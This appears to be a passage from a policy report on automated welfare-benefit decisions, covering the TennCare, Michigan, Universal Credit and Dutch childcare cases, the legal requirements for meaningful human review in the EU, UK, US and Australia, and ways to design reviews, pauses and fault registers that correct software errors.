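| Michigan unemployment fraud | April 2015: federal lawsuit | Refunds by August 2017; settlement final in January 2024 | About 2 years for refunds, almost 9 for compensation | The agency, then the state's highest court |
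| Universal Credit pay dates | 2018: four claimants go to court | New regulations in November 2020 | About 2 years | The Court of Appeal, then ministers |
| Dutch childcare benefits | August 2017: ombudsman's report | Courts change their reading in October 2019; redress unfinished in 2025 | About 2 years for the rule, more than 7 for redress | Courts, parliament and government |

### Tennessee's Medicaid class action

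Tennessee moved its Medicaid programme, TennCare, to a new eligibility system built by Deloitte in March 2019. While transferring its records, the state merged those of DiJuana Davis's family with another family's, KFF Health News reports. Her paperwork went to an address where she had never lived. She lost coverage for almost two months, and the hospital cancelled two operations. TennCare restored her coverage, but she became pregnant before she could rebook the operations and developed a life-threatening complication.

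Davis was one of 35 children and adults who brought *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a class action filed in 2020. Kimberly Hagan, TennCare's director of member services, told the court that none of their cases reflected ongoing systemic problems that TennCare had not already addressed or scheduled to fix. If she was right, correcting the plaintiffs' files and finishing the planned fixes would have been enough.

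Judge Waverly Crenshaw disagreed after a five-day trial. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) found that programming errors and design defects had kept the system from consistently checking every way a person could qualify. For example, someone who once received Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, may keep Medicaid if they lost that benefit only because their Social Security pension rose with the cost of living. The software needs a record of the old benefit to apply this rule. Crenshaw found that it failed to use necessary information that TennCare had, including information held outside the eligibility system.

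TennCare's notices said it had considered every basis for eligibility, so recipients had little reason to suspect an omission. TennCare also refused a hearing to anyone who could not show a "valid factual dispute". A recipient could agree with every fact in the notice without knowing that the software had skipped a category, so the policy kept out some appeals that could have exposed the fault. Crenshaw ruled that the policy violated the Medicaid Act and the constitutional right to due process.

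Avery and colleagues quote Crenshaw's finding that TennCare knew for more than three years that its notices had to cite a specific regulation. The agency kept citing a 95-page chapter of its rules instead.

The class includes everyone who has lost TennCare since 19 March 2019, except those who asked to leave. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024) called the ruling a win for thousands of people, but the ruling did not restore anyone's coverage. Crenshaw required two in-person attempts at mediation before he would consider ordering that, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*. Crenshaw (2024) confirmed in an order that September that the ruling was not final and that the time to appeal had not started. If mediation failed, he would hold a hearing on the remedy,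 and appeals could follow, according to Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*.

The plaintiffs wanted the state to restore coverage and to tell people how to ask whether they qualified for past benefits. They did not ask for damages, so a person who went without treatment in 2019 would get no compensation for that from this case, even if the plaintiffs won everything they sought.

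### Michigan's refunds and settlement

When Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed MiDAS's fraud findings, it included people who had never appealed. The review followed a federal lawsuit that claimants filed in 2015, and by August 2017 the agency had refunded about $21 million. The agency already had the records it needed, so it didn't have to wait for each person to prove their innocence.

The refunds returned the money the agency had taken but did not compensate people for the losses they suffered while they were without it. Another group of claimants, led by Grant Bauserman, sought damages in the state courts. Michigan argued that they had sued too late, and the Michigan Court of Appeals agreed. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2019, and in 2022 it held that the claimants could seek damages for a violation of their constitutional right to due process. A few months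 later, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

The settlement covered people from whom the agency had collected money. It excluded anyone who had defeated a false accusation before the agency collected anything, even if they had spent months on the case. Dedyaev argues that even after the settlement, the system did not return to being mainly a way to support claimants.

### Universal Credit and the early payday

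Universal Credit adds up a claimant's wages over monthly assessment periods that start from the date of the claim. Danielle Johnson's employer paid her on the last working day of the month. If the month ended on a weekend, it paid her a day or two early, so two months' wages could fall in one assessment period and none in the next.

Suppose a parent earns £1,000 a month, the first £300 does not count, and each pound above that reduces the benefit by 63p, the rate at the time. Over two normal months, the reduction is:

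2 × (1,000 − 300) × 0.63 = 882

If both wages fall in the same period, the parent gets the £300 allowance only once:

(2,000 − 300) × 0.63 = 1,071

The parent loses £189 because payday fell on a Saturday, provided the benefit is large enough to absorb the reduction. Payments also vary sharply from month to month, which makes rent hard to budget for. Neither a caseworker nor a payslip can help, because the wage data are correct and the software applies the regulations as the DWP reads them.

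Johnson and three other single mothers took the DWP to court in 2018. The High Court ruled in their favour in January 2019, holding that the DWP had misread its own regulations. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected the High Court's reading of the regulations but still found for the women, holding that the DWP's refusal to change them was irrational.

The DWP had argued that Universal Credit depended on automation and clear rules. It said an exception would mean paying to change the software or having staff adjust cases by hand, and that people paid on other cycles might then demand their own exceptions. The argument has some merit, since every exception adds code that can go wrong. But the women would keep losing money for as long as their paydays and assessment periods clashed, and those clashes could be predicted from the calendar. Lady Justice Rose accepted that a system of this size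 needed clear rules, but not that the DWP was unable to adapt the program to such a specific problem.

The department did not appeal. From 16 November 2020, new regulations let it move a monthly wage into another assessment period, so that each period contains one. The change applied to people who had never heard of the case, but it did not reopen earlier months. Even under the High Court's interpretation, other claimants might have recovered little of their past losses, because section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998 generally prevents a ruling that the DWP misread the law from entitling other people to arrears for the time before the ruling.

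The new regulations also left out people paid every four weeks. They receive 13 wages a year, so about once a year two fall in the same assessment period. One of them, Sharon Pantellerisco, challenged the way this exposed her to the benefit cap, a limit on a household's total benefits. She won in the High Court, but the Court of Appeal ruled for the DWP in October 2021.

### Dutch childcare benefits

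Dutch parents had a harder problem, because for years the courts supported the rule that was ruining them. The tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and they paid the rest. The authority used a risk model to select some applications for checks. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share, it could demand back the whole year's allowance.

Suppose a family has childcare costs of €10,000, receives an allowance of €8,000, and pays only €1,500 of its €2,000 share. On a proportionate reading, the allowance should cover 80% of the €9,500 actually paid, or €7,600, so the family must repay €400. On the strict reading, it must repay the full €8,000.

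The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, held that the law required the strict result. Parents could therefore lose an appeal even if they proved every figure, and each loss gave the tax authority more reason to continue. Publishing the rulings more widely would not have helped these parents, because the rulings were against them.

In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families who had used the same childminding agency, and called for compensation. The Council of State abandoned the strict reading on 23 October 2019 and allowed proportionate awards. It later acknowledged keeping to the old reading for too long. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

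The new interpretation changed later decisions, but families had already sold homes and borrowed money to meet the demands. The government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and more to those who could show larger losses. It also cancelled or paid off many of their debts. Parents didn't have to prove exactly what they had lost to get the flat payment, so someone wrongly charged €2,000 could receive the same initial amount as someone charged €20,000.

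Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply, and nearly 70,000 did. By 2025, the redress office had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Most had received the €30,000, but thousands were still waiting for a decision on further losses. The scheme at first left out former partners, who may have shared the debt, and children who had grown up with it, but the government later added separate payments for both groups. Parents who never applied remain outside the scheme, and those who want more than the flat payment still have to show the losses the demands caused, often a decade or more later.

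## What the law requires of human review

Dutch parents could take their cases to court, but for years judges applied the same strict rule as the tax authority. Some laws are meant to protect people before a case reaches court, by requiring an official to take part in an automated decision or to reconsider it on request.

Countries differ on whether it counts as human review when a caseworker confirms an automated decision she cannot change. Suppose she sees on her screen that a claimant's benefit is about to stop. She has four minutes for each case. She can read the file, but neither her instructions nor the software let her change the result, so she confirms it.

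### The EU ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Rijo notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) that refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a ban that applies even if nobody objects, although it is worded like a right that people have to claim.

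The GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. A benefits agency will normally need a law that authorises its automated decisions, because claimants have no contract with it and can hardly consent freely when they need the money for rent.

For decisions under a contract or by consent, Article 22 gives the person a right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. For decisions that a law authorises, such as benefit decisions, it mentions only "suitable measures". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that these measures must include at least the same three rights.

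Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on what the human does. EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that a token review does not count. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which then applied the same law, said in 2019 that reviewers must weigh the system's recommendation and have the "authority and competence" to go against it (ICO). The caseworker in the example has no such authority, so the decision is still solely automated despite her click. The agency is breaking the law unless legislation authorises the decision and provides the safeguards.

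The Dutch data protection authority took this approach in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824.99 million. Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026). Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports that the authority said human review must be able to change the outcome. Uber has appealed. If the fine stands, an agency whose caseworkers can only confirm automated results will find it hard to argue that a person makes its decisions.

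### A score that decides the case

Now suppose that the agency lets the caseworker change results, but she never does. The SCHUFA judgment may help the claimant here.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company for her data. It told her the score and described the method in broad terms, but would not disclose the factors or their weights. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

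The court held that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain a refusal because it did not make the decision, and the bank could not explain it properly because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling relied on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

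An agency's own records could also provide evidence that software is in effect making the decisions. Polish job-centre clerks changed fewer than 1% of profiles, which suggests that the software was choosing them. The accuracy of the profiles would not matter, because the CJEU considered the role the score played, not its quality. The argument would be much weaker against Allegheny County, where staff rejected about a third of the flags.

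The ruling less clearly covers a caseworker who uses her own agency's software. The CJEU was worried that, with two organisations involved, neither could be made to explain the result. A benefits agency holds both the software and the file, so it could argue that this problem does not arise and that the caseworker makes the decision.

The court said more about explanations in February 2025, in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. In the San Diego case, an explanation like this would give the amount the agency counted,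 $2,678.41, and the limit, $2,082.00.

A company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling that May and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. Agencies that buy their software from contractors could face the same orders. But the GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions covered by Article 22, so an agency may not have to provide it if it shows that a caseworker actually makes the decision.

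### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies whether or not a person makes the final decision. It classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency that relied on the caseworker in the example for oversight would breach Article 26, because she has no authority over the result. The Act sets no minimum time for a check, although four minutes may not count as the necessary support.

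Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers decisions that officials make on the basis of an AI output, so it still applies when a caseworker signs the decision.

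Benefit claimants cannot yet rely on most of these rules. The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before the postponed rules apply. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance.

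The Act also leaves out much benefits software, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Avola, the Dutch municipality's rules engine, is probably outside the Act for this reason, and so is a program that divides annual earnings by 26, as Robodebt's did. Robodebt could therefore have run in the EU without breaching Article 14, although the GDPR would still have applied.

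### The UK's new test

*Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI's guide for London's public bodies, explains that under UK data protection law, human review determines whether a decision is solely automated and is also a safeguard for people affected by automated decisions.

Until February 2026 the UK had the same ban as the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which generally allow automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules remain for decisions that involve sensitive data, including health data. In its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, Public Law Project objected that the change would take away people's right to human involvement in all significant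 decisions that do not involve such data.

The change matters less for benefits than for bank loans, because section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 already let a computer make benefit decisions if an official was responsible for its operation. Software that calculates Universal Credit from someone's wages therefore probably fell within an exception to the old ban on fully automated decisions. A fully automated decision about Personal Independence Payment uses health data, so it still needs either explicit consent or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest.

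The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", but it does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A minister can also decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether a particular kind of involvement counts as meaningful, so a future government could decide that a four-minute check is enough.

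For now, the most detailed guide is the regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It says that the human should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

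The caseworker in the example reads the file before the benefit stops, but she does not meet the criteria for influence and authority. The reviewer must meet these criteria in every case, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human review. A British agency would therefore probably fail the ICO's test if it relied on the Australian argument that a decision is human when a person runs the home-care algorithm and confirms the answers.

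If the caseworker could change the result, the four minutes would become the main issue. The draft sets no minimum time, but she would struggle to take the relevant data in a long file into account in four minutes. The agency could reply that this is plenty of time to compare one payslip with one income figure, and in a simple case it might be right.

The same ICO draft may exclude the simplest benefit decisions. It says that a decision involves some evaluation of personal information, "not just applying a rule that a human has already set". By that standard, a shop's system makes no decision when it rejects a type of payment card the shop does not accept. An income test also applies a rule that people have set, so if it is treated the same way, a claimant whose wages the software misread would have none of the new safeguards. The ICO probably does not intend this, because it lists refusing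 a benefit and determining tax due among decisions with legal effects. But its only social security example involves profiling, so it is uncertain whether an ordinary income test counts as a decision.

The ICO consulted on the draft guidance until 29 May 2026 and expected to publish the final version that summer. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as "forthcoming" on 13 November. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) expects the code in 2027.

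### The hearing that US recipients are owed

The US has no general law that requires a person to take part in an automated benefit decision. People who already receive a benefit rely mainly on the Constitution, which forbids states from taking property without due process of law. The Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

Under New York City's procedure in that case, a caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility had to discuss it with them first, and a supervisor then reviewed the caseworker's recommendation. The recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official for a further review and could send a written statement, but could not appear in person before the payments stopped.

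The Court held that this was not enough, because a welfare recipient may have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing. The city had to give recipients adequate notice of its reasons and a hearing before it stopped their payments. Recipients had to be able to speak, present evidence and question witnesses, and they could bring a lawyer. The decision-maker had to be impartial and decide only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing.

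New York's officials had more power than the caseworker in the example, and their review still fell short. Her four-minute review therefore does not count toward what *Goldberg* requires, but it does not violate *Goldberg* either. A state can let software propose ending a benefit if the recipient gets proper notice and a real hearing before the benefit ends. But the hearing officer must be free to reject the software's result, because an officer who had to adopt it would be basing the decision on that result instead of the evidence.

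Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court ruled that the government could end Social Security disability benefits without a prior hearing. It weighed three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take the benefit away, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the additional safeguard.

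The Court ruled against George Eldridge on all three factors. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so the Court assumed that recipients were less likely to be destitute without them. It considered the medical reports in such cases fairly reliable. Hearings for everyone would also have been expensive.

The factors would favour recipients much more in a dispute over a faulty Medicaid system. Recipients have low incomes, and a few weeks without coverage can mean a cancelled operation. The risk of error is high if the software fails to register forms that people have returned. Human review has value as a safeguard only if the caseworker can change the decision. Suppose a state ends coverage for 10,000 people a month and 1,000 of these terminations are wrong. A four-minute check of every case takes about 667 hours of staff time. If the caseworker can reverse terminations and catches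 half of the errors, the check saves 500 people's coverage and takes 80 minutes of staff time for each of them.

Courts do not apply *Mathews* as a formula, and they give weight to what an agency says a change would cost. The agency can be wrong, as Florida showed when it corrected its notices within months.

Under *Mathews*, courts must also consider typical cases, not rare exceptions. One family's wrongful loss of benefits is therefore weak evidence unless it shows how the system treats other people. In the Florida and Tennessee cases, the judges heard detailed evidence about how the software and the agency worked.

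The Supreme Court has never decided whether people applying for a benefit for the first time have the same constitutional right as those who already receive it. Federal Medicaid rules do give applicants a right to a hearing, and they require state hearings to meet the *Goldberg* standard. But a state does not have to hold a hearing if the only issue is a change in the law that automatically affects recipients. Those recipients would have to challenge the law itself in court.

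The main federal guidance on government AI is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights. Federal agencies must provide human oversight of such systems, train the staff who operate them and, where appropriate, offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

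The memorandum binds federal agencies such as SSA, but not the states that run Medicaid and SNAP. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover most state eligibility systems even if it applied to them. In 2024 the federal health and agriculture departments published nonbinding advice on AI for states that administer benefits, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that prompted it.

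### Australian laws that let a computer decide

Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The law treats a program's decision as the head's own, even if nobody looked at the case.

A provision that treats a computer's decision as an official's helps claimants in one respect, because they can appeal against it in the same way. *Pintarich*, a 2018 tax case, shows what can happen without such a provision. A tax official used software to generate a letter that appeared to waive some of the interest a taxpayer owed. The tax office later said that it had made no such decision. Two of the three Federal Court judges agreed, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching a conclusion, so the taxpayer could not rely on the letter.

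Section 6A does not require a person to check the result first. Parliament can add a power to correct the result, as it did in the Migration Act, which lets the minister replace some computer decisions with ones better for the applicant. In aged care, by contrast, the department reads the law as preventing assessors and delegates from choosing a different level.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation across its services (recommendation 17.1). People should have a clear path to review of automated decisions, and departmental websites should explain the process in plain language. Agencies should also make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Recommendation 17.2 was that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit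 automated decisions, including their technical aspects, fairness and ease of use.

The recommendations would have made Robodebt much easier to challenge, because anyone who read the published rules could have seen the averaging. An auditor could also have found wrong debts that nobody disputed. But neither recommendation requires that a caseworker or reviewer be able to change the result. An agency could publish its algorithm, explain it clearly and offer a review, and still bind the reviewer to the algorithm's result.

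The government accepted both recommendations that November. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), it committed to developing a comprehensive legal framework, but in its detailed replies it promised only to "consider" legislation and an audit body. The royal commission had asked for no more than that on those two points, so the government could accept the recommendations without ever passing a law.

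The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025, but the consultation had apparently not led to a general law by October 2026. That month, the Ombudsman found that the aged-care department had not followed two of the royal commission's recommendations.

A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations, including federal agencies, will then have to describe in their privacy policies how they use computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people. The requirement also covers programs that do a substantial part of the work for a human decision-maker, so an agency cannot avoid it just by having a person sign off on the decision. The government had also agreed to let people request meaningful information about how automated decisions are made, but the amendments did not include that right.

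### When a person signs

In the EU and the UK, it is fairly clear that a caseworker's approval does not count as human review if she cannot change the decision. The claimant therefore keeps the safeguards for automated decisions.

Suppose the agency rewrites the caseworker's instructions. She may now change any result if she gives written reasons to a supervisor, but she still has four minutes and still confirms every case. The agency can now argue that a person makes the decision. If that argument succeeds, the claimant loses the data protection right to human intervention, even though the check is no better than before. The Dutch municipality that uses Avola could make the same argument.

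A claimant who wants to show that the review was nominal needs to know how much time caseworkers have and how often they disagree with the software, but the agency holds that information. The ICO's draft tells organisations to record how a human took part in each decision. This record would help only if it contained more than the caseworker's name and the time of the decision. Agencies may also fail to recognise that their decisions are solely automated. Arnold & Porter reports that the ICO found many employers using automated recruitment tools were probably making solely automated decisions, and that several did not know or accept this. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also notes evidence that organisations apply the requirement for meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

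A right to human intervention after the decision can be just as weak. Neither the GDPR nor the UK Act states that the person who intervenes must be able to change the result. One can reasonably infer this requirement, since a right to contest a decision means little if nobody can change it. The ICO's second piece of draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), explicitly requires a review "with the possibility that you could change it". It also gives organisations one month to act on a request, or up to three months if the case is complex.

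A reviewer with full authority can correct a wrong wage figure or refuse to apply a miscoded rule, but cannot award money that the legislation does not allow. For example, human intervention would not have helped Danielle Johnson when two of her paydays fell in one assessment period, because the regulations had to change.

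## How to design human review that corrects errors

Suppose a formula sets a disabled man's home care at 158 hours a month, but the assessor who visited him thinks he needs 180. If the law allows a different figure, the agency still has to decide who can change the result and how. It could let the assessor change it herself, require a colleague's approval, send the case to a central unit, or allow her only to correct the assessment answers and run the formula again.

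### Four ways to change a result

Correcting the input is the right remedy if the assessor recorded that the man could get out of bed alone when he cannot. She changes the answer, and the formula produces a new figure within minutes. WashingtonLawHelp, a legal information site, advises people in Washington State to report wrong or missing assessment information in writing. The state's Department of Social and Health Services (DSHS) may then change the assessment or do a new one. If it refuses, the person can ask for a hearing. But correcting inputs can't help someone whose answers are all true, and an assessor who can change only the inputs may be tempted to enter a false answer.

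An override by the assessor is just as quick and also works when the answers are true. She enters 180 hours and writes that the man has needed two people to lift him since a fall, which the formula does not count. A later reader can judge her reason, and the agency would learn from fifty similar reasons that the formula has a gap. But another assessor might have left the same man with 158 hours. An assessor acting alone can also favour a friend or commit fraud. An agency that allows overrides should therefore not let the same person change a client's bank account number, as Ontario did.

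Requiring a second person to approve overrides makes fraud harder, and a supervisor who sees many overrides can make them more consistent. But approval also takes up the supervisor's time and may delay help by days. The approval rule should cover accepting a cut the software recommends as well as raising a recipient's hours of care, so that agreeing with the software is not the easier choice.

Some US states check SNAP cases before paying benefits. These checks cover ordinary decisions, not overrides, but they indicate how long a second look takes. One state spent under five minutes checking income alone and estimated 7.5 minutes for a broader check. Chohlas-Wood reports that this state projected from past cases that checking those selected by three simple rules would cut its payment error rate by about a quarter.

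Washington State has a central unit for exceptions to its care formula, which sorts people into 17 groups and gives each group a base number of hours or a daily rate. A case manager who wants more hours for someone describes the tasks involved and the alternatives already tried, and the local office must approve the request. A three-person committee at headquarters then has seven business days to decide, according to Washington DSHS's *Personal Care Exceptions to Rule* (2025). Washington DSHS's *Chapter 3*, a staff manual, shortens the deadline to three days for someone waiting to leave hospital. The deadline excludes the time the local office takes to prepare the request.

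Sending every request to one small committee should make decisions more consistent than letting each office make its own. But the committee can never approve more hours than the case manager requested, and if it refuses a person's first request, they cannot appeal to a hearing officer. They can appeal if they already had an exception and their total hours later fall. In one of the manual's examples, a client's total falls from 258 hours (158 from the formula and 100 from an exception) to 215 the following year.

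The committee also asks whether the client's situation "differs from the majority", a test that suits unusual cases. WashingtonLawHelp's *Get an exception to DSHS rules* gives the example of someone whose condition is missing from the state's list of complex conditions but limits them as much as a listed one. However, if the formula gives too few hours to everyone in a group, nobody in the group differs from the majority, so a unit that hears only exceptions is poorly suited to correcting the error. Australia's planned review route carries the same risk.

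| Arrangement | Speed | Consistency | Cost | Room for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input correction and new run | Minutes | High when the answers match | Low | Staff enter false answers to get the result they want |
| Caseworker override with written reasons | Minutes | Varies by caseworker | Low | One person can favour or defraud |
| Override with a second person's approval | Hours or days | Better if approvers share guidance | A second person's time | Collusion, or approval without reading |
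| Central unit | Days or weeks | Highest, for cases that reach it | Specialists and local paperwork | Managers can press one small group to refuse |

These ratings are judgements, because no study discussed here compares all four arrangements. DSHS's guidance for providers does not report how many exceptions the committee approves or what happens to the people it refuses.

An agency could combine the arrangements by letting the assessor add up to 25 hours for one month on her own authority while the central unit considers a lasting change. The man would get his 180 hours at once, and if the override was a mistake, the agency would provide at most 25 unnecessary hours of care.

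### Seeing the calculation

A reviewer who sees only the result can do little to check it. The review screen should show each input, where it came from and how the software used it. An officer looking at the false $5,850 debt would then have seen $1,000 of income in all 26 fortnights, which is strangely even for someone who had claimed a benefit for half the year.

A study of debt lawsuits offers some support for giving reviewers better access to the evidence. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court can issue a default judgment, much as Robodebt treated a lack of response as proof. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people reviewing such cases with and without an AI assistant that supplied citations. With the assistant, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 24–34% less time. The comparison does not show how much of the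 gain came from the citations.

A clear display can also make a wrong result more persuasive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. In home care, the assessor could write down the level of care she expects before she runs the algorithm, and a large gap between the two would prompt a closer look. This would be less useful for an income test, where the reviewer needs to check the figures rather than guess the total.

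### Protected time

Suppose an agency makes 720 decisions a day to cut or end a benefit. Each reviewer works 7.5 hours a day, spends six of those hours reviewing decisions, and costs $40 an hour, the rate that Chohlas-Wood assumes.

| Time per review | Reviews per person each day | Reviewers needed | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 72 | 10 | $3,000 |
| 30 minutes | 12 | 60 | $18,000 |

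If the agency promises a thorough 30-minute review of each decision but hires only ten reviewers, they can complete 120 reviews a day. The other 600 decisions must wait, go out unchecked or get a much quicker review. To protect review time, the agency must therefore limit each reviewer's caseload as well as set a minimum time in the instructions.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how error detection improves with effort, using an AI model that checked figures from company accounts. The model caught none of the planted errors when it could not look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each level used 25 faulty drafts, and the results don't directly show how people would perform. An agency could still usefully run a similar test with its own staff to measure how many more errors they catch with each extra minute of review.

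The agency could also give every decision five minutes and the most doubtful tenth another 30. That would take 16 reviewers and $4,800 a day. Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* recommends this kind of targeting because no state can sustainably review every case, and it advises agencies to check afterwards whether the selected cases contained errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which results reach the reviewers. If the five-minute check misses a wrong decision, the longer review won't catch it.

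Software could help reviewers choose what to check. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, bringing a state's error rate below 6% typically cost about seven times as much when reviewers used risk scores alone as when they also had AI flags pointing to specific discrepancies. The advantage depends partly on the assumptions that reviewers take five minutes to check a flagged item and correct 80% of the real errors flagged, whereas an ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. The AI was hypothetical, and it could not flag a job that the applicant had never mentioned.

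### Independence from savings targets

Giving reviewers more time will not help much if managers reward them for savings. A spreadsheet ranked Robodebt officers by the debts they raised. Dedyaev reports that New York's labour department publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in unemployment fraud but could not document the figure for state auditors. A reviewer who cleared an innocent claimant would have reduced that total.

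SNAP's error rate is more balanced because it counts underpayments as well as overpayments. From October 2027, states with a rate of at least 6% will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of benefits. This gives them a strong reason to fund reviews, but only of errors that count towards the rate. In fiscal year 2024, underpayments of up to $56 a month did not count. U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?* advises states to concentrate on larger errors, which is sensible for avoiding the penalty, but a household underpaid by $20 a month would still lose $240 a year. The rate also leaves out people who receive nothing, so it gives states no reason to reopen wrongful refusals.

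Agencies could instead judge reviewers on their accuracy in a sample of decisions that includes refusals and small errors, and keep the review budget separate from any savings target. The cases in New York and Australia show the risk of savings targets, but neither shows what happens when an agency removes them.

### Payment and collection during review

A person who loses their income during a review may give up before it ends. To prevent this, the agency can keep paying a disputed benefit and stop collecting a disputed debt until the review ends. It also has to stop its software from pursuing the debt, as the automated calls to the Australian pensioner showed.

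Freezing a benefit cut until the review ends costs money, and slower reviews cost more. Suppose 1,000 people dispute the end of a $300 monthly benefit, reviews take two months and 400 people win. The agency pays $240,000 to the winners, which it owed them anyway, and $360,000 to the others, some of which it may never recover. Halving the review time would halve the $360,000. US Medicaid and Social Security already have rules for such freezes, but the evidence here describes how the rules work without measuring how many more people complete a review because of them.

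### From one fault to everyone affected

When a caseworker overrides a result because of a software fault, she should be able to record the fault where her colleagues can see it. A fault register would list the symptoms, the number of reports, the approved workaround and the expected repair date. Without one, hundreds of people may solve the same problem separately, or stop reporting it, as Ontario's caseworkers did. De Troya and colleagues explain that if nobody at the Dutch municipality pools complaints, nobody may file a change request, and the developers will not correct the software. The municipality does send incident reports to its contractor, but one participant could not tell whether these described individual cases or were only technical logs.

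A register also needs someone with a deadline for each repair, or workarounds can stay in use for years, as they did in Texas.

Sometimes the next batch of notices is due to go out before the agency can make a repair. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes letting staff who deal with individual applicants ignore an AI's evaluation, and letting others who watch for system-wide problems switch the AI off. A benefits agency could similarly give a named official the power to hold notices. Before 10,000 notices go out, staff might check a random 100. If they usually find two mistakes and this time find ten, the official holds the batch.

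An official with the authority to pause automated decisions also needs software that can be paused, which Colorado lacked when its system was ending disabled people's coverage. The pause also has to last. The official who switched off Robodebt's automatic debts believed that her pause did not. Requiring written reasons and approval from someone outside the programme before a restart would make it harder to reverse a pause quietly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* offers a framework, but the Colorado and Australian cases did not test such a rule.

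An agency also needs to correct the wrong decisions it has already made. Federal SNAP law requires a state to restore the money promptly when it discovers that it has wrongly denied or underpaid a household. If the state's own unlawful practices caused the error, it must also take steps to prevent a recurrence. To find everyone the error has already affected, the agency needs to record how its software produced each figure, so that staff can search for, say, every debt based on averaged income.

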